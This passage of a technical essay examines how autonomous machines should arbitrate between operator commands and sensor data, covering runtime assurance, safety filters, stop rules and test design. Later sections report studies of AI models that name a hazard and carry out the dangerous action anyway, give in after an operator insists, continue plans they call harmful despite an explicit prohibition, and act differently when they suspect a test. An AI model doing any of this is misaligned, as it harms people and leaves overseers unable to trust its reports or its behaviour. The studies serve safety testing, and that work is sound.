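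A designer can add a failure monitor, which prevents the safety system from acting on a dead or outdated signal. The monitor won't catch a plausible but wrong reading, such as a distance that is 5 meters too long. And when it blocks the safety system, nothing checks the complex controller. That may be acceptable in a fighter jet with an alert pilot, but a driverless truck should slow down or stop when it loses its safety check.

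When the data fit more than one state, as when the truck's two position sensors disagreed about the stop line, a stronger fix is to test each command against every state the data can't rule out. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that the machine may take an action only if it is safe in every remaining state. If no action qualifies, a separately verified fallback takes over. Ordinary Simplex is the special case in which the data leave only one state.

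With this repair, a poor sensor makes the machine less useful instead of less safe, as long as the true state remains among those it considers. Wan and colleagues also proved how much usefulness a machine must give up:

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the chance that the machine permits an action when it is dangerous, and β is the chance that it forbids the same action when it is safe. δ measures how much the machine's inputs differ between the two situations, from 0 if they look the same to 1 if they never overlap. When δ is 0, the two error rates add up to at least 1, as in the two-worlds proof. The freight yard's sensor raises an alarm in 99% of hazardous cases and 1% of clear ones, so δ is 0.98 and the error rates must total at least 2%. Stopping on every alarm reaches this minimum, with each error rate at 1%, so no other rule could reduce both using that sensor alone.

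Other fixes use a margin instead of a list of possible states. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) enlarges the forbidden region around an obstacle as the position estimate becomes less certain. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) calculates how far disturbed input could shift a neural network's estimate of the machine's state, then adjusts commands to be safe within those bounds. Both methods guarantee safety only if the error stays within an assumed limit.

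### Filters that change a command as little as possible

Simplex replaces a rejected command completely, while a *safety filter* looks for the nearest safe one. The usual method uses a *control barrier function*, written h, which measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive inside the limits and zero at the boundary. Each command must satisfy the barrier condition

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current state),

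where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. One step can therefore use up at most a fraction γ of the margin. Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the original.

Suppose a drone must stay inside a boundary, h is its distance from the boundary in meters, γ is 0.2, and the filter acts once a second. At 10 meters, the drone may approach the boundary at no more than 2 meters per second. The filter leaves a command to approach at 1 meter per second unchanged and reduces a command to approach at 3 to 2. After a second at 2 meters per second, the drone is 8 meters away and the limit is 1.6. The limit keeps falling as the drone gets closer, so the drone never crosses the boundary.

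Researchers disagree about whether switching or filtering gives smoother control. Hobbs and colleagues warn that switching can make a machine jerk back and forth between two controllers, and recommend filters as gentler. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) instead lists this chattering as a drawback of filters, and favors Simplex for machines with little computing power.

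A filter is no better than Simplex when the position is wrong. If the drone's reading overstates its distance to the boundary by 10 meters, the filter will let it fly up to 10 meters past the boundary. The analysis of a recent filter in *Policy Library CBF* (2026) assumes that the robot's picture of its surroundings is valid.

In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) require the barrier condition to hold in every state that the readings allow. They tested this on a real drone that flew laps inside a square boundary while they falsified one of its two position readings in one direction. With the ordinary filter, the drone left the boundary when the false reading was constant, scaled down or shifted, but not when it was noisy. The new filter brought the drone back and kept it inside in every case. However, the second set of readings was a copy of the first. Two real sensors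 would differ slightly even when both worked, which would leave the filter with a larger range of possible positions.

Sometimes no command satisfies every condition. If one reading puts the drone past the eastern boundary and another puts it past the western one, it would have to fly west and east at once. The proof assumes this never happens, which the researchers say is hard to verify in general. In their tests, the drone fell back on a command of zero velocity, but a drone can't hover for long.

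An earlier paper, *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024), gives a way to check for this in advance when up to s sensors may be wrong. If the system stays observable after the removal of any s sensors, the readings leave only a finite number of possible states. A safe command is then always available if, after the removal of any 2s sensors, the remaining ones still determine the quantities in the safety limit, even if they don't determine the rest of the state. For example, a truck that must stop before a line needs reliable information about its distance from the line, but not about its sideways position. The test drone had only two position readings in each direction, so this guarantee does not cover it.

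### Arbitration graphs

An *arbitration graph*, first used for robot soccer, is a more flexible kind of priority list. Each behavior, such as following a lane or parking, has one condition for starting and another for continuing. A component called an arbitrator finds the behaviors whose conditions hold, ranks them by priority, cost or some other scheme, and runs the highest-ranked one. One arbitrator can be an option under another, so engineers can add a behavior without rewriting the whole list.

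*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Spieker, Le Large and Lauer, 2024) adds a check on each command. If the highest-ranked behavior's command fails the check, the arbitrator tries the next behavior, down to a last resort, such as stopping, which runs unchecked. The paper demonstrates this in Pac-Man, with a bug that left the path planner unable to produce a valid command. The next option, a random move, would have hit a wall, so Pac-Man stayed in place. That was safe because the ghosts were far away. If a ghost had been in the next square, staying in place would have lost the game, and the design would not have prevented it because the last resort is unchecked.

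Spieker and colleagues report that the method also reduced the risk of accidents in driving simulations. But the same model of the situation usually determines which behaviors apply, how they rank and whether their commands pass, so one false reading can corrupt all three. A check with its own sensor would be safer. A designer could then include an outside command as another high-ranking behavior and still have the check reject it when it is dangerous.

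### Confirmation by a second person or channel

A machine can wait until a second source supports a command instead of calculating whether the command is safe. This works to the extent that the two sources don't fail together. Bansal and colleagues proved a version of this for software. Suppose a car's obstacle detector and the safety layer that checks it both use laser data cleaned up by the same program. A fault in that program can make both miss the same obstacle, so the safety layer's guarantee no longer holds.

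However, their safety layer can use lane positions, because the obstacle detector does not depend on the lane detector. This let the simulated car ease off the throttle for an obstacle in the next lane and complete its route, whereas an earlier version stalled after an emergency stop. But the two detectors use the same sensors, so dirt on a lens could corrupt both. They are independent only while those sensors work, which the paper assumes.

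Repeated requests can also defeat a confirmation rule. Wan and colleagues consider a checker that wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe proposals, and a planner that keeps submitting new ones until one passes. If all the proposals are unsafe and the checker's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 40% after 10 proposals and 92% after 50. The planner does not have to be malicious, since AI planners routinely try again after a rejection. Wan and colleagues propose calculating the whole set of safe actions at once, with a limit on the chance that it contains an unsafe one, and letting the planner choose from it.

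The same arithmetic applies to people. If a car's request goes to another remote assistant after each refusal, one will eventually approve it wrongly. A refusal should therefore stand until there is new evidence, and every confirmer should have to agree. Confirmation takes time, so it suits a maintenance bypass in a chemical plant better than a collision alarm.

### Easy to stop, hard to start

Under an asymmetric rule, the machine accepts restrictive commands on weak evidence but requires corroboration for permissive ones, where it matters most.

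The difference in harm often justifies this. In the freight yard, a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, so the truck should obey an unexplained order to stop even if only one such order in 500 is justified. Wan and colleagues' work gives a further reason. An unverified source can do no harm by removing actions from the permitted set, because every remaining action has already passed the check, but it can do harm if its report alone can waive the check. For example, if reporting high confidence lets a planner skip the check, a faulty planner that always does so is effectively unchecked. The robot that walked off the table because a person promised to catch it had a waiver of this kind.

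The main objections to asymmetric rules concern this argument's assumption that the fallback is safe. One is that a forged stop command can disable a whole fleet without defeating any safety system, because the vehicles are working as designed when they stop. The calculation for the yard treats each stop separately, but many stops at once can do more harm than the same number spread over a month. For example, 20 trucks stalled at the yard's only gate would keep out a fire engine.

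Designers can reduce the risk of forged stop commands by requiring more approval for commands that affect more vehicles. Anyone near a truck could stop that truck, but stopping the whole fleet would require approval from two people. The second approval would have to be available within a minute or so, because a dangerous software defect can make a fleetwide stop urgent. I know of no test of this design, so designers would have to weigh that delay against the risk of forgery themselves.

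### When stopping fails

The other objection is that stopping can itself be dangerous. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, collected public reports of driverless vehicles that stopped in the wrong place:

| Year | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | San Francisco | Robotaxis repeatedly made unplanned stops that blocked buses, light rail and streetcars |
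| 2023 | San Francisco, North Beach | About 10 robotaxis stopped at the same time and blocked narrow streets |
| 2024 | Austin | Several vehicles pulled over in severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp |
| 2026 | Austin | A vehicle stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance crew until first responders moved it |

These vehicles all caused harm without hitting anything. It is unclear from the reports how often stopping fails, because Tandon and colleagues did not count harmless stops or the collisions that stopping prevented. The reports are strong evidence that a stopped vehicle is not always safe, but not that vehicles should stop less often.

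*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two terms that engineers often treat as equivalent. A safe state poses no unreasonable risk, whereas a minimal risk condition is the state a vehicle can reach after a failure, which may still be too risky. Some of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on a city street and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the driver behind reacted, and concluded that this fallback was unsafe under their assumptions.

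Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can carry out a suitable emergency maneuver by itself. By the same principle, a truck should not drive onto a rail crossing unless there is room for it on the far side. If a stop command arrives while the truck is on the tracks, it should clear them before stopping.

"Stop" would then mean "go to the nearest acceptable stopping place", which the truck would have to find using a map and sensors that may also be wrong. A false position could make it drive on when it should stop. Limiting how far it may travel after a stop command, such as to the length of the crossing plus the truck, would contain that error, much as the redesigned MCAS limits total movement. The truck should still brake for anything its sensors detect in its path.

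### The designs compared

The table marks each result as proved, measured or a judgment. "Proved" includes results that follow directly from the rule, and "limits" means the safety limits the designer specified. Simplex and filters don't protect against anything outside those limits, just as a collision check did not help in the Austin school bus incident.

Designs that check a command against every possible state hold up best. Because they check whatever command arrives, their guarantee still holds when both the command and some of the sensors are corrupted. This is consistent with the two-worlds proof because these designs also block some safe actions. The guarantee requires that no more sensors are wrong than the designer assumed, that a safe action exists, and that nothing alters the command after the check.

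| Design | Command corrupted | Sensors corrupted | Both corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command always wins | Obeys dangerous commands (proved) | Choice unaffected (proved) | Acts on a wrong command (proved) |
| Sensor always wins | Choice unaffected (proved) | Missed and false overrides (proved) | Acts on a wrong reading (proved) |
| Fixed priority list | Works if a sound source outranks the command (proved) | Fails if the top source is wrong (proved) | Usually fails (judgment) |
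| Simplex using one estimated state | Stays within limits (proved); no collisions in simulation (measured) | Can break limits (proved) | Can break limits (proved) |
| Filter using one estimated state | Stays within limits (proved) | Drone left its boundary in three of four tests (measured) | Can break limits (proved) |
| Simplex or filter using every possible state | Stays within limits (proved) | Stays within limits under the conditions above (proved); drone stayed inside with one false reading (measured) | Stays within limits under the same conditions (proved) |
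| Arbitration graph with a check | Lower accident risk in simulation (measured) | Ranking and check can fail together (judgment) | Likely to fail unless the check has its own sensor (judgment) |
| Second confirmation | Blocks errors that the second source does not share (judgment) | Helps if the second source uses other sensors (judgment) | Fails if one cause affects both sources (proved) |
| Asymmetric rule | A false "go" needs support, but a false "stop" succeeds (proved) | A false alarm stops the machine; a missed hazard needs a second channel (judgment) | Mostly needless stops, which are harmless only where stopping is safe (judgment) |

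## How can a precedence rule be tested?

Several ratings in that comparison are only judgments. A designer can replace them with measurements by running the machine through every combination of good and bad inputs. The plan below uses the freight-yard truck as its example, but it works for any machine that receives commands and has sensors.

### Thirty-six cells

The command is "proceed" or "stop", and the hazard, a worker on the crossing, is present or absent. The command can also be right, mistaken or forged. Right and mistaken commands both come from the real operator, who looked at the right crossing in the first case and the wrong one in the second. A forged command comes from someone else but passes the signature check. The sensors can be right, faulty or spoofed, which means an attacker has made them give a false reading. If we assume for simplicity that faulty and spoofed sensors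 always give the wrong reading, there are 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations.

All 36 cases can happen. A correct order to proceed becomes dangerous if a worker walks onto the crossing after the operator has looked. An operator who looked at the wrong crossing may order a stop that happens to save someone. Each row of the table covers all three states of the command.

| Order | Worker on the crossing | Sensors | Reading | Conflict | Cells |
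|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Yes | Right | Alarm | Yes | 3 |
| Proceed | Yes | Faulty or spoofed | Quiet | No | 6 |
| Proceed | No | Right | Quiet | No | 3 |
| Proceed | No | Faulty or spoofed | Alarm | Yes | 6 |
| Stop | Yes | Right | Alarm | No | 3 |
| Stop | Yes | Faulty or spoofed | Quiet | Yes | 6 |
| Stop | No | Right | Quiet | Yes | 3 |
| Stop | No | Faulty or spoofed | Alarm | No | 6 |

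Half the cells contain no conflict, but the tester still needs them as controls. If the truck stays put when the order is "proceed", the sensor is quiet and the crossing is empty, it may have broken down, so its refusals in other cells are not evidence that it follows a precedence rule. ConflictVLA-Bench paired false commands with valid ones for the same reason. The nine cells with a stop order and an alarm check that the truck can stop at all. In the six cells where a worker is present but the order is "proceed" and the sensors are quiet, no precedence rule can help, so these cells measure the danger that remains under any rule.

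The truck receives only four combinations of order and reading, and each occurs in nine cells. A rule that uses only the order and the reading must act the same way in all nine, as in the two-worlds proof. If the truck also has a useful check, such as one for implausible readings, its behavior should differ between some of those nine cells. For a fair test, faults should occur at random, while forged orders and spoofed readings should come at the worst moment, because an attacker would choose that moment.

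### What to record

A missed override can occur in the nine cells where the order is "proceed" and a worker is on the crossing. A false override can occur in nine others: three where the order to proceed is correct and the crossing is empty, and six where the order to stop is correct. In the remaining 18 cells, the command is mistaken or forged but the truck would hit nobody by obeying it, so the tester records only collisions and needless stops.

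The tester should also record how long each decision takes and note the slowest, because a truck moving at 10 meters per second travels that far during each second of delay. The tester should also record whether the machine alerts a person to the conflict and whether the person then has time to act.

A test of a machine that uses language must record its actions as well as its answers. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six AI models on 11 laboratory and household tasks in which something in the scene made a harmless-sounding instruction dangerous. The models chose the dangerous action in 14% of runs when asked in a chat what a robot should do, but carried it out in 47% when they controlled a simulated robot arm. The rate rose from 2% to 80% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and did not measurably increase for the three closed-weight models.

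Across all settings, the models flagged the hazard before acting in 73% of the unsafe runs. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash identified that pouring bleach into acid would release chlorine gas, poured it anyway, and planned to mention the gas in its final report. A tester who checked only whether the model had told the operator would have recorded this run as a success.

The tester should also repeat the order in every cell where the truck refuses it, to check that the refusal lasts. In Alt's test, a simulated operator responded to each refusal by insisting up to three times, without adding any information about the hazard. This pressure accounted for 41% of all unsafe runs. Claude Fable 5.2 followed the original instruction in only 2 of 220 runs with the robot, but complied in 54 more after the operator insisted.

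### Why a single score misleads

Suppose the operator orders the truck to proceed on 1,000 approaches. There is a hazard on 100 of them, and on the other 900 the crossing is empty and the order is right. The sensor has the same error rates as before.

| Rule | Missed overrides | False overrides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stop | 0 | 900 | 10% |
| Always obey | 100 | 0 | 90% |
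| Stop on any alarm | 1 | 9 | 99% |

A test should report missed overrides as a share of the cases that required an override and, separately, unnecessary overrides as a share of the cases that did not. Counting only missed overrides favors a truck that never moves, while counting all correct decisions can rank a truck that drives at 100 workers far above it.

A test should follow each run to its end instead of stopping when the arbiter makes its decision, because low error rates may not ensure that the mission succeeds. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested a monitor that rejects commands that would make a simulated car's mission impossible, such as one that skips a required checkpoint. When the monitor looked one step ahead, it detected 97% of the bad situations and wrongly rejected only 1% of good commands, but the car completed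 just 52% of its missions. When it looked four steps ahead, it detected 86% and wrongly rejected 8%, but the car completed 72%. The one-step monitor reacted too late for the fallback to save the mission.

Agreement scores can hide errors in the same way. Alt used a language model to judge the written answers, checked 50 of its verdicts by hand, and agreed with 48 of them, or 96%. But the model had rated only three of the answers unsafe, and Alt disagreed with two of those three. The results from the simulated robot don't have this weakness, because software scored them from the positions and contents of the objects.

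The 36 cells should not count equally in a total either. In most real approaches, the command is right and the sensor works, so a simple average gives the rare cells far too much weight. The tester can weight faults and mistakes by how often they occur, but nobody knows how often attacks will occur, so the tester should report the results for forged and spoofed inputs separately.

### How many runs are enough

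If the truck fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that it gets through n runs without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, solve the equation for small medical trials:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 300 runs produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.99%. A common shortcut, 3/n, where n is the number of runs, gives 1%. One failure in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%, and the tester would then need 473 runs in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%.

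These numbers apply to each cell separately. Eight clean runs in each of the 36 cells make 288 runs, but the failure rate in any one cell could still be as high as 31%. Showing that the rate is below 1% in every cell takes 10,800 clean runs in total. To show that a risk is below the yard's threshold of about 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 clean runs in the relevant cell.

Whether a test finds harm also depends on how carefully the tester looks for it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, warns that finding no harmful events does not prove a treatment harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thorough the search was. For the truck, a log that records collisions but not near misses would make a poor rule look safe.

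Repeated runs of the same scene are not independent. If the tester runs ten scenes 30 times each, and the truck always behaves the same way in a given scene, the 300 runs count as only ten trials, too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 26%. Alt's test had 11,480 runs but only 11 tasks, so the analysis treats the task as the independent unit. On that basis, the overall rise from chat to robot is clear, but most of the smaller steps between them are not.

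### Why linked faults belong in one test

Suppose the truck's detector misses 1% of hazards and the operator misses 5%. A tester who measures these rates separately and multiplies them would expect both to miss the same hazard 0.05% of the time. But suppose the operator watches the same camera image the detector uses, and half of the detector's misses are caused by glare that also hides the hazard from the operator. Both then miss the same hazard about 0.5% of the time, ten times as often as expected. To find this, the tester has to add glare to the camera image and show that image to both the detector and the operator.

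According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing tested pilots' responses to MCAS on the 737 MAX by moving the simulator's stabilizer directly, without simulating the false angle-of-attack reading that could cause the movement. The pilots therefore felt the nose drop and the column grow heavier, but did not get the other alerts that the false reading set off on the two accident flights and the Lion Air flight before the first accident. None of those three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. The tester should simulate the cause, such as a bent sensor, and let the simulator generate all its effects.

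### Fault injection

In *fault injection*, the tester corrupts an input and watches what the system does. This is usually safest in a simulator. *Robust Global–Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors* (Elgouhary and El-Wakeel, 2026) describes a test of an arbiter in a simulated race car that had to overtake a slower car. One controller followed a planned line around the track, and another steered toward gaps detected by lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The arbiter, trained by trial and error, blended the two controllers' commands. A separate check stopped the car if an obstacle was too close or the data were too old.

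The researchers added random errors of about 5 centimeters to the lidar readings, delayed each scan by 200 milliseconds, and replaced 30% of scans with the previous one. They then made some forward beams show a false obstacle 10 centimeters away in 0%, 20% or 40% of scans. As false obstacles became more common, the arbiter's rate of safe overtaking fell more slowly than that of a planner that checked possible paths against each scan. The planner mostly failed by running out of time or getting too close to the other car.

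Without added faults, the arbiter succeeded in ten out of ten runs and the planner in nine. This does not show that the arbiter is better, since even ten clean runs are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 26%. The timing results are more informative. A new command was due every 33 milliseconds, and both systems were sometimes late. The planner averaged 24 milliseconds and the arbiter 32, but the planner had a slower worst case (62 milliseconds, compared with 47).

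The test covers only part of the grid. The false readings added nonexistent obstacles, but none of the faults made the lidar miss a car entirely, which is the more dangerous error. Elgouhary and El-Wakeel also corrupted only the sensor. Tsai and Hariri corrupted only the commands, and found that a Simplex design that checked only for immediate driving dangers detected none of the bad commands, because each was safe to carry out at that moment. Neither study tested the cells in which both inputs are wrong.

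Existing tools make it harder to test faults that affect several sensors at once. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) finds that most fault-injection tools handle only one or a few types of sensor, and that no existing classification groups camera, lidar and radar faults together by root cause. A tester who wants heavy rain to degrade all three sensors at once therefore has to link the faults by hand.

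Some faults arise in the computer itself. A *hardware-in-the-loop* test runs the driving software on the real onboard computer while a simulator supplies the road and the sensor data. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a setup that delays sensor data, shifts the apparent position and angle of the sensors, and flips individual bits in the processors. The bit flips can reproduce the kind of corrupted data that Airbus suspected in the JetBlue incident, which a test of the sensors alone would miss. Using real hardware also makes the measured time to decide more reliable.

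### Finding the cases to test

The grid contains only the errors its author thought of. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is a method for finding others before testing starts. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they get, identify the control actions that could be unsafe, and work out how each could come about. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists four ways in which an action can be unsafe. For the truck's brakes, they might look like this:

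| Way of being unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The action does not happen | The truck does not brake for a worker |
| The action happens and causes harm | The truck brakes on a rail crossing |
| It happens at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The truck brakes after it has entered the crossing |
| It lasts too long or not long enough | The truck releases the brakes while the worker is still there |

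The 36 cells treat each decision as a single moment, so they don't cover the last two rows. A tester could add a run in which the alarm stops for half a second while the worker is still on the crossing.

STPA can also expose accidents in which nothing breaks. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a system can take an unsafe action even when every component works properly. For example, the driverless cars that blocked ambulances and buses had stopped as designed. *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (2021) divides the causes of unsafe actions into unsafe behavior by the controller and inadequate feedback or other inputs. For a precedence rule, these correspond to a bad rule and bad information. STPA does not estimate how likely these causes are, so it can guide the tests but not replace them.

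### Proving that the arbiter follows its rule

Fault injection tests only some of the possible situations, while *formal verification* proves mathematically that a model of the system has a certain property in all of them. Formal verification suits arbiters because they are often small.

Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, verified a software copilot for an air taxi. The aircraft has three position sources: satellite navigation, lidar and motion sensors. Tall buildings can disturb the satellite signal, so the copilot marks a source as unreliable if it disagrees with both of the others, and recommends a replacement. The pilot makes the final decision. The researchers proved, for example, that if the pilot rejects the warning, the aircraft keeps using the same source.

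The work exposed nine errors. In one, the copilot ignored the pilot's answer. In another, it could recommend a replacement without checking that the replacement was reliable. The researchers also found that declaring one variable incorrectly let the checker "prove" false properties. A tester should therefore include some properties that ought to fail, to confirm that the checker rejects them.

These proofs show that the copilot follows the rule, but not that the rule is good. If the pilot wrongly rejects a correct warning, the aircraft will keep using the bad position, as the rule requires. The model also assumes that the pilot always answers promptly.

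In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked out the positions and speeds at which each of the system's advisories is safe. They proved that aircraft will not collide if they start in one of these safe regions and the system issues only advisories that are safe for their current positions and speeds. They then compared these regions with an early version of the ACAS X table at about 648.6 billion points.

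With a three-second delay before the pilot responds, 97.7% of the points were either safe or had no better advisory available. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, a different advisory would have been provably safer. In one case, "do not climb" put an aircraft on a collision course when it would otherwise have passed safely. The researchers traced this largely to poor timing estimates in the table, and the developers began to correct them.

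Many of those 15 billion points may be harmless, because the proof assumes that the pilot follows the first advisory forever, but the real system could correct it a few seconds later. Other assumptions make the result too favorable. The model assumes that the other aircraft flies in a straight line and that sensors are perfect, so it covers none of the cells with faulty or spoofed readings.

Proofs can also show that the rule itself is unclear. At the physics laboratory CERN, engineers used *model checking*, which automatically searches a program's possible states, on an industrial safety controller. According to *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software* (2022), they found mismatches between the program and its specification before the system went into service, and sometimes the specification was at fault. Some other functions had too many possible states for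 the search to be practical.

### Paired runs and edited records

Nobody can yet verify a large language model in this way, so researchers compare runs that differ in one respect. Alt paired each dangerous task with a harmless version of the same scene, replacing the bacterial culture with sterile medium or the knife with a wooden spoon. The two GPT models acted dangerously in at most 10% of runs in any setting, but when they controlled a robot they left 20% and 28% of the harmless tasks unfinished. Across all the models, 37% of the unfinished harmless tasks came after a robot movement had failed, so not every unfinished task was a refusal.

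Another method, which Anthropic has used on its own models, starts from the record of a real incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the UK AI Security Institute incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people outside the test. They took the summary the model would have used to continue its work and added facts indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about the target.

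After about four added facts, the model usually answered that its plan would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but even with 16 added facts it continued with the plan in every run. When the researchers also added an explicit prohibition, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Six of the seven models in this experiment often continued with a plan that they called harmful when asked, which a test made up only of questions would have missed.

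### What a simulated test can't show

A simulator contains only the faults someone put into it, and before the Qantas accident nobody would have thought to include repeated spikes. How a simulator presents a scene can also determine the result. In one of Alt's tasks, the "mug" the robot was to pick up was only a picture on a monitor. When a text log described it as "on the screen", models acted dangerously in 50 of 60 runs, versus 30 of 60 with camera images. Most had treated the log as describing a real mug standing on the monitor.

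AI models are harder to test because they may notice the simulation. If a model believes that nothing around it is real, it may take risks it would otherwise avoid, and the test will overstate the danger. If it believes that someone is testing its behavior, it may be unusually careful, and the test will understate the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues encountered both problems when they ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises. Claude Mythos 5 took the most serious prohibited action in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, but GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool outputs as fabricated in 89% of runs. Newer Claude models took that action in 1% of runs or fewer, but they suspected a test of their behavior far more often than Claude Mythos 5, which suspected one in 2% of runs. The researchers therefore could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

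Evidence on how much such suspicion matters is mixed. In Alt's test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted dangerously in 24% of the runs in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others, but the suspicion may have been more common in easier tasks. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a model's awareness of being tested altered its behavior, in different directions for different models. It also cites an experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested had little effect on open-weight models' answers. A model may also suspect a test without writing it down, so a low count of written suspicions is weak evidence that suspicion was rare.

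Testers can make models less likely to suspect a test. Alt put one or two ordinary tasks before each dangerous one, because in early versions of the test, models had often become suspicious when the hazard came first. Other methods start from real use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes replaying a real session and adding the test at the end. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), researchers had GPT-5.2 continue real conversations with identifying details removed. Its measured rate of test awareness was within 2.6 times the rate in actual use, much closer than in most traditional tests.

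Replayed sessions, however, contain few dangerous conflicts because these are rare in ordinary use. The tester has to write most of them, and the written conflicts are the parts a model is most likely to recognize as artificial. The tester can also run the arbiter on a real vehicle or robot without letting it act, and record what it would have done in each conflict. This provides real sensor data and commands, but it can't show how people would have responded if the machine had refused.
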